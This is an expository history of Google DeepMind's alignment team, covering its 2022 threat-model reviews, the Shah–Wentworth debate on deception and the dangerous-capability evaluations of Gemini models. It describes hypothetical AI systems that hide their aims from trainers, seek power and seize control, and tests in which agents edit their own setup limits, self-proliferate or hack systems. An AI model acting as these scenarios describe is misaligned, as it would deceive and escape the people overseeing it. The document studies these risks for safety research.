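One path to catastrophe is misaligned power-seeking, in which a system gains power because power helps it reach a goal its designers did not intend. The other is the interaction of multiple systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop or replace.

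| Technical cause | Path: misaligned power-seeking | Path: interaction of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Cohen and coauthors | Critch; Christiano's first story |
| Goal misgeneralization | Soares; Hubinger | None |
| Both | Carlsmith; Christiano's second story; Cotra; Ngo; Shah | None |

Half of the accounts are in one cell, and the reviewers concluded that alignment researchers agreed more about the sources of risk than their public disputes suggested. This agreement is weak evidence that the shared view is correct, because the reviewers chose the most popular writings, whose authors read one another, and left out accounts in which the main cause is people's poor decisions about using AI.

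The boundary between the two causes is also less firm than the grid suggests. The reviewers admitted that one bad reward among a huge number would make a failure count as specification gaming, even if that reward had made no difference. One commenter argued that real feedback can never meet their standard, because it depends on observations, which a capable enough system could fake. Shah replied that he wasn't interested in a scoring process that works in all possible situations. An intern at EffiSciences argued in *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* (2023) that the classification was inadequate because some of the accounts needed finer distinctions between technical causes.

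The reviewers liked explicit assumptions, a mechanism for how a model becomes misaligned, and a close connection to deep learning. They credited Ngo with describing a particular kind of deep learning system, which would let researchers study the threat with experiments. Cohen and his coauthors argued that an advanced agent rewarded for keeping a room at a set temperature would discover that its reward really came from the thermometer, and would tamper with the thermometer. DeepMind's own tampering papers from 2020 dealt with a similar problem. The reviewers praised the argument's clear assumptions, but objected that it barely addressed how people would build AGI and explicitly did not apply to supervised learning, in which a system learns from labeled examples.

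In Christiano's first story, a society uses AI to pursue whatever is easy to measure, until human values no longer steer it. The reviewers found this believable because science and social media already show milder versions. But they thought that without an adversary, people might keep finding acceptable measures, and that the result might be little worse than a world run by shareholders or corrupt officials. Shah's account treats all of deep learning as a search for programs that score well. The reviewers thought it left out so much about training that its likelihood was hard to judge.

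### Carlsmith's six claims

Carlsmith's report shows how a careful argument could do badly by this standard. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, such as science or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith estimated the chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by breaking the argument into six claims:

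1. Building such systems will become possible and affordable.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of those in use will seek power with serious effects, such as more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
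6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each claim a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the six to get about 5%. The first claim's probability was 65%, so the other five multiply to about 0.077, the same as if each were about 60%. The total is sensitive to small changes. If someone put each of those five at 80%, the result would be

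0.65 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.21

or about 21%. The reviewers suspected that this method leads to low totals, because people hesitate to put any single claim near 100%. Carlsmith treated 5% as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could also happen in ways that break one of the assumptions, and would have added a couple of percentage points for that.

The argument for the third and fourth claims is that power is useful for almost any goal. If a system plans in pursuit of the wrong objective, more options will usually help it. Carlsmith considered several ways to prevent this, including giving systems only short-term goals, keeping them specialized and controlling where people use them. Each looked technically difficult, commercially unattractive or both.

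The reviewers thought that breaking the argument into claims helped people find where they disagreed, and that worries about power-seeking had held up over time. Their main complaint was that Carlsmith gave no development model, meaning an account of how anyone would come to build these systems. Without one, the 65% had little support, and the reviewers had trouble getting concrete research questions out of the report. They also complained that it ignored recent progress in machine learning. These gaps mattered to the reviewers because they wanted to choose experiments, though they might not matter to a government deciding how seriously to take AI risk.

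The reviewers preferred Cotra's account. In it, a company first trains a model called Alex to predict large amounts of data, then rewards it for doing well on many tasks, as judged by people. Alex becomes a skilled planner. It learns that it is a model in training and how its judges think, and behaves well because that earns reward. When people's control weakens, it seizes power. Each stage suggests something to look for in a real model, such as whether it can tell that it is in training. The reviewers thought the post was long and some of its details unnecessary, but praised its account of how a deceptive model could arise.

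### The team's own threat model

The reviewers then asked themselves which story was most likely if misaligned AI did cause an existential catastrophe. They agreed on one that they considered closest to Cotra's. In the outline of the team's strategy that Krakovna and Shah posted in March 2023, it goes roughly like this:

1. Developers reach AGI by scaling up foundation models, which are large models with broad training, and then applying reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of the model's answers supply the reward. They need few further fundamental innovations.
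2. The system learns to pursue goals coherently in new situations. It also comes to understand its own situation, including that it runs on a computer and that people are training it.
3. Through specification gaming and, to a slightly greater extent, goal misgeneralization, it ends up with a goal its designers did not intend.
4. It chooses actions for their consequences and seeks power. The team expected this to develop mainly during RLHF, where planning helps more than it does in predicting text.
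5. It hides its aims, and its designers don't notice, partly because it is hard to work out what a neural network is doing internally.
6. The people in a position to stop it may not understand the danger in time, if society responds poorly to earlier warning signs.

This story doesn't include an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. According to Wiblin, in December 2025 Shah still considered catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. Someone could accept the six steps as the most likely route to a misalignment catastrophe and still consider misuse a greater danger.

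The reviewers published their consensus about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They already expected AGI to come from large models trained with human feedback, an idea they could have taken from earlier language models but not from ChatGPT's success.

### What eight team members thought of the case for ruin

The team had also been debating a much more pessimistic view. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted a list of 43 arguments that AGI was likely to kill everyone. That August, Krakovna (2022) posted *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, a collection of eight colleagues' opinions on the list.

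They broadly agreed with many of the technical arguments. They thought AI could surpass human ability, and that a sufficiently intelligent unaligned system could easily take over. They also accepted that an AI that learns to solve the problems people want solved will be able to solve some that people don't want it to solve, and that even a perfect training objective doesn't guarantee that the system will adopt it. Most agreed that corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, conflicts with choosing actions purely for their consequences, though some thought developers could avoid building systems that choose this way.

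The DeepMind researchers disagreed most with the idea that someone must perform a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. They accepted that the period of acute danger had to end, but several thought cooperation, regulation or more limited AI systems could end it. They also rejected Yudkowsky's complaint that there was no plan, or at least the assumption that survival required the kind of plan they thought he meant.

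The team was split on whether the world could cooperate to avoid AGI, whether abilities would outrun alignment, and whether people could check a plan powerful enough to matter. Respondents often agreed with an argument as stated but not with its implications for risk, and Krakovna thought she should have asked them to rate the two separately. She also sorted each row of answers from "agree" to "disagree", so readers cannot follow one person's views from row to row. Nor can they tell who had changed their mind since 2020, because there was no earlier survey for comparison.

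The survey is more useful for its list of what the team might do next. Krakovna listed several questions behind the disagreements, including "Will we know how capable our models are?" and whether AI would become useful for alignment research before it became good at deception. She then suggested five directions for work:

- helping people cooperate to avoid unaligned AGI
- limiting how far systems reason from consequences, for example by rewarding sound methods instead of good results
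- better monitoring and control of what models can do
- experiments on whether training teaches models to evade detection
- more interpretability research and more feedback on models' methods

Eight months before Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Krakovna's list of suggested work included monitoring capabilities but not side effects. She later said the team went on to work on nearly everything she had suggested.

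### The sharp left turn

Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Phuong posted an analysis of Soares's threat model, the "sharp left turn", on the same day as the survey, according to the dates in Krakovna's collection. Soares, who worked at MIRI, predicted that an AI's abilities would at some point spread rapidly to many fields, and that the methods keeping it aligned would fail at the same time. Krakovna said in an interview that team members had understood this idea in different ways, and that they would want to direct more of their research at it if it was likely enough.

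The four researchers divided Soares's prediction into separate claims: abilities will spread to areas where nobody trained the system, alignment methods that used to work will fail during this transition, and people will be unable to intervene because they won't notice in time or won't find a new method fast enough. They treated as optional the ideas that abilities in different fields will spread together and that this will happen in a sudden jump.

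They also proposed mechanisms, which Soares's post had mostly lacked. A model with a permanent memory might accumulate knowledge until it reached a critical point. Or many of a model's skills might improve steadily while the lack of one other skill held them back. If the model then gained that skill, such as an understanding of how its own training worked, it could suddenly make much better use of everything else it knew.

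The literature review was sceptical of Soares's original argument, which relied heavily on a comparison with evolution. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce but did not make reproduction their aim once they could think for themselves. The reviewers answered that developers can try to produce a robust goal, which evolution never did. They also saw little evidence of sudden jumps in ability, since training usually produces new abilities gradually.

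In November 2022, Krakovna, Varma, Kumar and Shah posted a second analysis, of a plan for surviving a sharp left turn. Under the plan, developers would find an AI model with the right goals beforehand and rely on it to preserve those goals through the transition. Krakovna later called the sharp left turn a special case of the team's consensus threat model, which requires that abilities generalize widely and that people fail to intervene. It doesn't require a sudden jump or that alignment methods become fundamentally inadequate.

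If dangerous abilities arrive gradually, developers can watch test scores rise and prepare. But if they arrive all at once, a model's failure on a hacking test in March is weak evidence about the model its developers will train in June. The case for regular testing therefore depends on Soares being wrong about the jump, or at least on jumps being small enough for tests to detect.

### Wentworth's objection

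John Wentworth, an alignment researcher outside DeepMind, thought the team's consensus model had more parts than a catastrophe required. RLHF already rewards some deception directly. If human raters mistake a bad answer for a good one, training strengthens whatever produced it, even if the AI has no plan and isn't seeking power. Wentworth expected something like Christiano's first story. Companies would put AI in charge of more and more because it was profitable, and systems that misled people in ways that gained influence would tend to make more money. He found the team's story plausible too, but argued that a story with fewer assumptions should get a higher probability.

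Shah, speaking only for himself, replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which doesn't help anyone find a solution. He wanted details that covered much of the probability of catastrophe and gave researchers somewhere to start, and he thought explicit deception did both. He guessed the odds were 20 to 1 (about 95%) that a misalignment catastrophe would involve explicit deception. If the AI knows that its designers would object to what it is doing, researchers can try to extract that knowledge, which should be easier than teaching it all of human values.

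Wentworth replied that people mostly deceive others by first deceiving themselves. A model might also acquire habits that mislead people without representing those habits as misleading, and a search of its reasoning for a plan to deceive would find nothing. Shah then loosened his claim, saying that the model only had to compute, at some point and in some form, a reason for preferring the deceptive action. Wentworth doubted even that, since part of being intelligent is never considering most of the worse options, but they agreed this point was not central.

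Neither Shah nor Wentworth had data, and Shah's figure of 20 to 1 was a guess. His second requirement, that a detail give researchers somewhere to start, is sensible for planning research, but it doesn't make the detail any more likely to be true. A team that follows it may come to favor threats it knows how to study. The disagreement also affects which tests are worth running. In Shah's story, a misaligned system would need skills such as deception and hacking to escape control, so testers should watch for them. In Wentworth's, much of the harm comes from ordinary profitable work, so a model could do a lot of damage without doing well on tests of those skills.

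### From the threat model to a plan

In June 2022, Krakovna divided alignment research into components and enablers. Components are parts of an aligned system, such as correct feedback and training that makes the system adopt the intended goal. Enablers make the components easier to get right, and hers were interpretability, the study of bad incentives, and foundational theory about agents and their models of the world. She did not include capability tests in either category. The bad incentives still included side effects, along with reward tampering and power-seeking. Krakovna wrote that she and her colleagues had found some ways to measure an agent's impact, but that applying them to more complex environments would take more work.

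Nine months later, the strategy outline used the same division but organized the enablers by what they would detect. Interpretability and cross-examining models would reveal misaligned reasoning, capability evaluations and research on predicting abrupt changes during training would reveal new abilities, and other work would look for signs that a model was pursuing goals. Phuong led the capability evaluations, in collaboration with other laboratories, while Everitt's causal work continued as a separate project. Side effects were no longer listed. Although the June list surveyed the whole field and the March one covered only a single company's teams, capability testing, which was absent from the June list, had become one of the team's "big bets" before the merger.

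To explain the plan, Krakovna and Shah described training as a path through all possible models. By default, the path ends among highly capable but misaligned models. The team hoped to find a point where things start to go wrong, such as when training rewards deception, and steer toward aligned models from there. Developers have some advantages, since they choose the training data and can go back and start again. But they have to know when to intervene, and capability tests could help by showing when a model begins to understand its situation or becomes able to deceive people.

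The threat model supports other work at least as well as it supports testing. If faulty feedback is part of the problem, better feedback is a direct remedy. If deception goes unnoticed because researchers can't read a model's reasoning, they should improve interpretability. If leaders may fail to act in time, someone should talk to them, and Krakovna was leading outreach inside the company. In his 2021 slides, Shah started from a similar worry about bad generalization and did not mention capability tests.

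Krakovna and Shah described their components as similar to OpenAI's, but they were less confident that these would work by default, so they relied more on interpretability and capability evaluations. This lower confidence does not explain all of the team's later tests. The 2024 evaluations of deception, self-proliferation and self-reasoning closely match the consensus threat model, but the questions about biological and nuclear risk are mainly about misuse, which the 2022 reviews had left out. A 2025 post by Krakovna, Phuong, Shah and others on how to evaluate and monitor models for scheming, also in Vika's collection, is closer to the original worry.

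Impact penalties could also have had a place in the plan. The reviewers' definition of specification gaming covers an agent that breaks a vase because nobody penalized it. The reviewers also described power as having more options, and attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for gaining options as well as for losing them. Someone could therefore have proposed it as a remedy for power-seeking without changing the risk model. The obstacle was the development model, because the team expected AGI to come from large models trained with human feedback, and the side-effects researchers had tested their measures only on grids. If the team had expected AGI to come from agents trained in simulated worlds, the same fear of power-seeking would have been a reason to continue the side-effects research.

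## What the researchers said about their reasons

The team's plan may have left out impact penalties because they fit poorly with large language models, but this is an inference. The researchers discussed their reasons in a job advertisement, forum comments, interviews and two summaries of the team's work, where they said much more about why they took up new subjects than about why they left old ones.

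The last side-effects paper depended heavily on Krakovna. Richard Ngo, a coauthor who also wrote one of the ten threat models in the 2022 review, mentioned the paper in an October 2020 blog post, *What is past, and passing, and to come?* It was his first published paper, but he wrote that he had mostly done the engineering and that the project was Krakovna's "brainchild". If so, the research could have ended just because Krakovna found something else more urgent, without any decision by the team.

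### The job advertisement of May 2022

Nineteen months later, Shah and Irving's job advertisement gave a public sign that the wider Alignment team had changed subjects. They listed eight examples of past work that team members had led, including work on side effects, causal influence diagrams and a method for stopping agents from tampering with their feedback. They then reported "some movement away from previous research topics" over the past year and described seven current projects.

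Three of the projects were conceptual. Researchers were studying threat models in which people have to judge an AI by its results because they can no longer follow its methods, examining arguments about how hard alignment is, and comparing ways to divide the problem into parts. The other four were experimental:

- building examples of systems that learn a different goal from the intended one
- explaining "grokking", in which a network that has already mastered its training examples suddenly gets much better at new ones after further training
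- making tools to interpret large language models
- testing the usefulness of feedback on how a model reaches an answer, as opposed to the answer itself

None of the seven projects tested for dangerous capabilities or concerned a product. Only the interpretability project was explicitly about large language models, and Shah and Irving told engineers that many of the team's projects used smaller models. Irving's Scalable Alignment team did concentrate on large language models. It said it did so because people can communicate with such models, which helps with safety research, and because the models may themselves cause harm, both soon and in the long term.

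Shah and Irving didn't name the topics the team was leaving. A topic's place on the list of past work doesn't prove that the team had dropped it, because the list also includes causal influence diagrams, and Everitt's group posted *Discovering Agents* three months later. It is safer to infer that the team had dropped side effects, since no further paper on them followed. People who write job advertisements want their team to sound attractive, but they have little reason to invent a change of direction or misdescribe projects that new employees will soon see. The advertisement is therefore good evidence that the change was under way between about May 2021 and May 2022, after GPT-3 but before ChatGPT, and at least eleven months before the merger.

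According to the advertisement, a researcher who wanted to start a project had to find willing collaborators and convince a manager that it would reduce existential risk about as well as anything else they could do. Shah and Irving explained that requiring this theory of change kept people from doing interesting conceptual work that never connected to the situations the team feared. Under this rule, useful side-effects research could still be passed over if the alternatives looked more useful. Shah and Irving did not say when the team adopted the rule or whether anyone had stopped a project because of it.

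One applicant asked in the comments under *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* whether a scientist on the conceptual projects would need practical knowledge of machine learning. Shah said yes, though he could imagine hiring someone who reasoned very well and coded rather badly. He did not trust conceptual reasoning from people who knew very little about how AI systems work in practice. His own judgment about what to work on was therefore meant to depend partly on current systems, as it had under the standard he proposed in 2021.

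### Shah in the spring of 2023

Wiblin and Harris published their first interview with Shah in June 2023, but they probably recorded it before Google announced the merger in April. In it, Wiblin mentions that he had listened the day before to a podcast episode released in March. If they recorded it around then, Shah was giving his views a few months after ChatGPT appeared, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, and before any reorganization.

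Shah said that colleagues who already worried about existential risk now felt more urgency. Others had joined DeepMind to do interesting machine learning and had not thought much about AGI. AGI now seemed much more real to them, and they were more open to arguments about risk. A third group was puzzled that anyone was surprised, since the new systems had been predictable from what people had seen a year or two before. Shah said he felt some of this puzzlement himself.

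"A year or two before" would be roughly 2021 and early 2022, when DeepMind was building large language models such as Gopher and Chinchilla and the Alignment team was changing topics, so language models could have influenced Shah's choices well before ChatGPT. He likewise said in the December 2025 interview that his expectations about AI progress had changed little over the years. Since at least 2019, he had thought developers would need reinforcement learning to build powerful AI, so he was less surprised than others when they applied it to language models.

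ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have affected the people around Shah more than Shah himself. His company used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had changed their minds about safety. According to the transcript from 80,000 Hours, the careers organization behind the podcast, he recalled that everyone, with perhaps one exception, named some improvement in what AI could do, such as GPT-4. This helps explain why the safety team found a more willing audience. But Shah was describing what changed the minds of researchers at the company, not how safety specialists chose their projects. Someone can decide that safety matters more without having a view on whether to study impact penalties or test models for hacking skills.

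Wiblin suggested in the 2023 interview that companies now needed the safety team's work to make their products safe to release. Shah agreed, saying that alignment, or more broadly getting models to do good things and not bad ones, was "sort of the bottleneck" to getting useful products out. He added that colleagues working on fairness, privacy and disinformation were also attracting more interest.

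This is direct evidence that products were creating demand for safety work, probably before the merger. But it came in answer to a leading question, and product teams can be interested in research without controlling it. Much of the effort Shah described came from him rather than from product teams. He spent a good deal of time trying to get DeepMind to build alignment into its core priorities, and he expected most of his impact to come from advising an AGI company, probably DeepMind, on how to align its systems. That goal gave him reason to move his team's work closer to the company's main models even if nobody asked him to.

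The capability tests had also begun, and Shah said DeepMind's own models had not convincingly passed them. He said the tests were meant to show how much protection a model needed and, ideally, to give a warning shortly before a model became able to take over the world. Until then, he thought it fairly reasonable for companies to keep releasing models without much debate about whether they were aligned in that extreme sense. This reason for starting the tests would apply with or without Gemini.

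### An argument that bears on impact penalties

Shah told Wiblin that conceptual research was "fraught". He said most conceptual arguments have counterarguments nobody has thought of yet, so they should change people's minds only slightly. He made an exception for an argument about rewards.

The reward function affects a neural network only through the adjustments its scores cause during training. If two reward functions would have caused the same adjustments throughout training, the network will turn out the same whichever one the designer used. Even if the network pursues one of the two, knowing which one the designer wrote isn't enough to tell which one it pursues.

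Shah did not mention side effects here, but the argument applies to impact penalties because they are part of the reward. Suppose a robot trains in rooms where vases are the only things it can break. A general penalty for irreversible damage and a narrow penalty for broken vases would give identical scores in those rooms. The robot may therefore learn to protect only vases, and a better formula for measuring impact would not prevent this. More varied training would help.

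A researcher persuaded by this argument could reasonably conclude that writing better penalties was no longer the most important part of the problem. The argument doesn't depend on language models, since it applies equally to an agent trained in a gridworld. If there were evidence that it persuaded Krakovna to stop working on side effects, it would therefore support the view that the researchers' own judgment ended that work. She and Shah did co-write the paper on goal misgeneralization, which is about this kind of failure, but that is weak evidence of why she stopped.

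### What Krakovna said afterwards

About a year after the threat-model posts, Krakovna looked back on several of them in forum comments. She still endorsed the team's categories and its consensus threat model, and used them in her talks. She said writing about the sharp left turn had helped her understand the idea "better (or at all)".

She had also become less sure how likely large language models were to become deceptive in the way the consensus model described, because such deception requires them to pursue goals quite strongly. The best models seemed to her surprisingly unlikely to choose actions for their consequences, given how capable they were. Researchers had made some progress on capability evaluations, but it was not yet clear how well these measured the properties that mattered.

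Krakovna said the reviews had clarified her thinking, but did not say that they had changed what she worked on. The team meant *Threat Model Literature Review* to guide its choice of projects, so some influence is likely. She also said that the team was by then working on nearly all the directions she had suggested in 2022. This is harder to interpret, because she was close to the team's planning and may have suggested things it was already inclined to do.

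Krakovna gave her personal views on AI risk in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*. Her central threat model was misaligned power-seeking, and she put the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next 15 years at around 10%. She said her view of AI risk rested about 60% on conceptual arguments and 40% on empirical examples. It would therefore be in character for her to change research subjects because of an argument, without waiting for an experiment to fail.

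There is no known direct statement of why she stopped working on side effects. Her forum comments on the 2022 posts don't mention the subject. She may have given a reason in a talk or a personal review of her year.

### Work the team did explain stopping

The team has said explicitly that it left some other subjects. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (August 2024), Shah, Farquhar and Dragan named three "big bets" of the previous year and a half and gave a reason for each. Amplified oversight, which helps people judge the work of AI systems that may know more than they do, was meant to supply the right training signal. Frontier safety was meant to establish whether models were capable of causing a catastrophe at all. Interpretability might help with both.

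The grokking project did not become one of these bets. It was listed as a current project in May 2022. In the 2023 interview, Shah said he was just finishing it and that the science was good, but the hoped-for benefit to alignment hadn't fully appeared. In 2024, Shah and colleagues wrote that they would do no more research of this kind because other work was more promising, though they would be glad to see others do it.

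In 2024, the team concentrated its interpretability effort on sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. It later moved most of that effort elsewhere. Shah and Farquhar (2026) explained in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that researchers had tried the technique on a range of practical tasks and got mostly negative results.

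In both cases the team tried something, found it less useful than hoped, and said so. It could have judged impact penalties the same way. The lack of a similar statement about them is only weak evidence that it didn't, because the 2024 summary covered work published from 2023 on, more than two years after the last side-effects paper. If Krakovna simply moved on from a project that was mostly hers, there may never have been a team decision to announce.

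The 2024 summary also weakens the idea that the team derived its new program from the threat-model reviews. Shah and colleagues admitted that the three bets did not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk, and said the team was now mapping the risk of misalignment to set better priorities. They also wrote that frontier safety had so far focused mainly on misuse, which the 2022 reviews had left out. The reviews may have shaped the bets on oversight and interpretability, but they can't fully explain the dangerous-capability tests.

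### Speaking as employees

Everyone quoted so far worked at DeepMind or Google DeepMind either when they spoke or when they did the work. Shah began the 2025 interview by saying his opinions were his own, not Google's. He later recommended outside auditors, partly because they would not have the biases of people inside companies. Krakovna thought safety researchers at AI companies might suffer "some epistemic distortion" from cooperating with colleagues who make AI more capable, but she considered the effect fairly weak.

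Both of them criticize the industry. Krakovna has written that racing to build AGI is bad, and she signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, though she later thought it was somewhat premature. But an employee can more easily criticize a race among companies than say publicly that a manager ended a project for commercial reasons.

The official summaries need similar care. Shah told Wiblin that Google was "very paranoid" about anything it said it was doing, which in his view made its statements easier to trust. Such caution should reduce false claims, but it doesn't prevent omissions. These sources are therefore least informative about pressure from managers, and the lack of complaints in them is poor evidence that there was none.

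### When Gemini began to shape the agenda

The most useful statement about product work came in July 2026, long after the events. Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team had historically worked on more conceptual approaches to alignment that it hoped would still work for superintelligence. They said it had avoided Gemini's current priorities, which took a lot of effort and seemed "poor analogies for future risks". They added, "Recently, we've changed our approach."

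The researchers said they made the change partly because they now thought current models were probably similar to the first systems that could substantially speed up AI research, enough for progress on aligning one to carry over to the other. Some features of today's models might also persist in later ones. And if Gemini models were soon to drive AI research themselves, aligning those particular models was important. The team now picks projects likely to be useful for future systems and works with the Gemini teams to get those projects into production.

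All of these reasons concern what AI will be like, and none involves an instruction from the company. Shah had given a related example seven months earlier, when he said that a year or two before, Google DeepMind had not tried to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, because its models weren't capable enough for the resulting misuse to be a serious worry. By December 2025 they were capable enough that jailbreaks had gone from a product problem to one that mattered for severe risk, and the company was trying to stop them.

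In the same interview, Shah said that over the past year, "maybe two years", his team had increasingly needed people to implement safety measures in Gemini. That meant more software engineering relative to machine learning research, although he still wanted people with the research skills to build good evaluations.

By working backward from these statements, one can estimate when each change began.

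| Change | Who dated it | Approximate start |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment team moves away from earlier topics | Shah and Irving, May 2022 | May 2021 or later |
| Team makes its three big bets | Shah and colleagues, August 2024 | February 2023 |
| Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain | Company announcement | April 2023 |
| Need shifts from research toward implementation | Shah to Wiblin, December 2025 | December 2023 to December 2024 |
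| Monitoring AI systems becomes a priority for experiments | Shah and Farquhar, July 2026 | Mid-2024 |
| Alignment researchers take up Gemini priorities | Shah and Farquhar, July 2026 | Probably after August 2024 |

The dates are rough, and people tend to remember gradual changes as tidier than they were. A version of the 2024 summary dated October would move the start of the big bets to April 2023, the month of the merger. But Krakovna and Shah had already described capability testing as a big bet in March 2023, so the earlier date fits better.

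If the later accounts are roughly right, Gemini's needs did not drive the change of topics in 2021 and 2022, because the team was still avoiding that kind of work well after the merger. Shah and Farquhar might have preferred to remember their earlier choices as principled, but they were admitting that they had since changed their minds about a policy they once defended, which makes their account somewhat more credible.

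Their statement was about alignment research, so it may not cover the capability tests. The Frontier Safety part of the team was testing Gemini models and publishing the results by March 2024. A researcher can test Gemini for hacking skills without trying to improve the product, so both accounts can be true. But the tests meant that part of the team was working with Gemini well before the alignment researchers took up its priorities.

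The team's leadership had also changed by then. In October 2024, Dragan, almost a year into her job, said she was thinking about what the team's portfolio should be and often had to explain to senior Google executives which threat models worried her researchers. The company therefore had a way to influence which projects the team chose after the merger, even while the alignment researchers were keeping their distance from Gemini.

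## The experiments: testing Gemini models for dangerous capabilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out the reasoning behind the capability tests in May 2023, a month after Google announced the merger and before it released any Gemini model. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, including Phuong and Dafoe. The authors thanked participants in two February 2023 events, a discussion of the paper's topic and a workshop on capability tests, so the project was under way before the merger.

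### Ability and tendency

Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They wanted developers to find out whether a model can cause such harm and, separately, whether it is inclined to.

They proposed that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. This rule is based on ability because tendency is much harder to test. A model's answer that it would accept a shutdown is weak evidence of what it would do if it could actually prevent one. To establish that a model's tendencies make it safe, a developer has to know how it will behave in situations that nobody has thought to set up.

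The researchers listed nine dangerous abilities: hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building AI systems, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being trained, tested or used) and self-proliferation. The list covers both misuse and misalignment, since some of these abilities would mainly help a human attacker, while situational awareness would mainly help a misaligned model avoid oversight.

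Under the proposal, a developer begins testing before a large training run, using earlier or smaller models to predict how the new one will score. It repeats the tests at intervals during the run. If a result is worrying, the developer can pause, work out why the ability appeared, change the training or settle for a weaker model. It releases the model gradually, starting with a few users, and keeps testing afterwards, because users find applications it did not foresee and it may give the model new tools. The developer shares serious results with regulators and other companies, and protects dangerous models more strongly against theft.

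The older research had a small place in this scheme. Shevlane and colleagues cited Everitt's 2021 paper on incentives as an example of a more theoretical way to assess risk. They also wanted to test whether models tend to seek power, and on that subject they cited later papers by Krakovna and Turner, who had earlier developed the main impact measures.

### The first tests, on Gemini 1.0

For *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, published in March 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 in its Ultra, Pro and Nano sizes.

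In the persuasion and deception tests, paid participants chatted with a model. In one test, the model tried to be good company, and participants then rated how much they liked and trusted it. In another, it had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to click a suspicious link or run unfamiliar code. In a third, it tried to persuade participants to give a cash bonus to charity. In the last, it argued for an answer to a factual question, sometimes a false one. Many participants enjoyed the conversations. The models were better at moving people toward true answers than false ones.

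The hacking tests were mostly capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find hidden text. These are easy to score because the player either finds the text or doesn't. The Gemini models solved some basic challenges but did badly on those that required a long series of steps.

In the self-reasoning tests, the agent had to notice and change something about its own setup that was getting in its way. For example, a limit on its output length might prevent it from finishing a task until it edited the file that set the limit. The models rarely managed this without a lot of help.

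A language model only produces text, so the researchers had to build a program around it before it could attempt such tasks. The model wrote its reasoning and a command, and the program ran the command and returned the result, which the model used to choose its next step. Such prompts and programs are part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. The scores therefore depend on the researchers' skill as well as the model's.

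Phuong and colleagues found no strong dangerous capabilities, but found early warning signs. The models were most advanced in persuasion and deception, where the tests involved something chatbots do every day. The other tests required a model to act reliably over many steps.

### Measuring partial success

Self-proliferation tasks test whether a model could obtain money or computing power and set up copies of itself. Most take many steps, and an early model usually fails partway through. A score of zero does not distinguish an agent that fails at once from one that nearly finishes, so Phuong and colleagues split each task into milestones. If the agent missed one, they set up the task as if it had succeeded and let it try the next.

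Suppose the task is to get an open-source language model running on a new server. A simplified version might have four milestones, with these invented success rates:

| Milestone | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Rent a server | 50% |
| Log in to it | 80% |
| Install the software and download the model | 25% |
| Start the model and get an answer from it | 40% |

The average success rate is about 49%, which makes the agent look half able to do the task. But it has to pass all four milestones in a row, and the chance of that is

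0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.04

or one in 25. If the researchers only ran the whole task ten times, they would have about a 66% chance of seeing no success at all. The milestones reveal that the agent has some chance and that installing the software is the main obstacle. If a later model raised that one rate from 25% to 100%, its chance on the whole task would rise to 16%.

The multiplication can underestimate an agent that would have found a route the researchers didn't plan. It may also overestimate an agent that would have left its server in a mess, because each new milestone starts from a clean state.

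The researchers also measured how much help an agent needed. At a difficult step, the model proposes several actions and a human expert chooses the best one. A choice among eight proposals supplies three bits of information, because 2³ = 8. An agent that needs this help at three steps has received nine bits. If it had chosen at random among its own proposals, it would have made all three choices correctly about once in 512 attempts. The number of bits is a rough measure of how far an agent is from succeeding, and it can fall from one model to the next even when both fail the whole task.

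Phuong and colleagues also commissioned professional forecasters to predict when a model would score highly on the tests. Their median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the area. The early end of that range was about right for hacking. By November 2025, Google's latest model had solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in a newer, harder set of hacking tests, and Google had retired the older tests because they added little to the new ones. Self-reasoning has developed more slowly. The same model solved only 3 of 11 challenges in later situational-awareness tests. These comparisons with the forecasts are inexact because the researchers kept replacing the tests.

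### From Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 3 Pro

DeepMind's researchers repeated the tests on Gemini 1.5 in 2024. Under the Frontier Safety Framework, introduced that May, Google formally compares the results with critical capability levels (CCLs), thresholds at which a model could pose severe risk without added safeguards. Google also sets alert thresholds, meant to warn when a model might reach a CCL before the next assessment.

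The AI Agent Index, a database of AI agents, includes Google's findings on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' technical knowledge increased from Gemini 1.5 Pro through 2.0 to 2.5 Pro, but none could consistently help someone through the hardest stages of making a weapon. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no Critical Capability Level (CCL), but it did reach the alert threshold for hacking. Google responded with a plan to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

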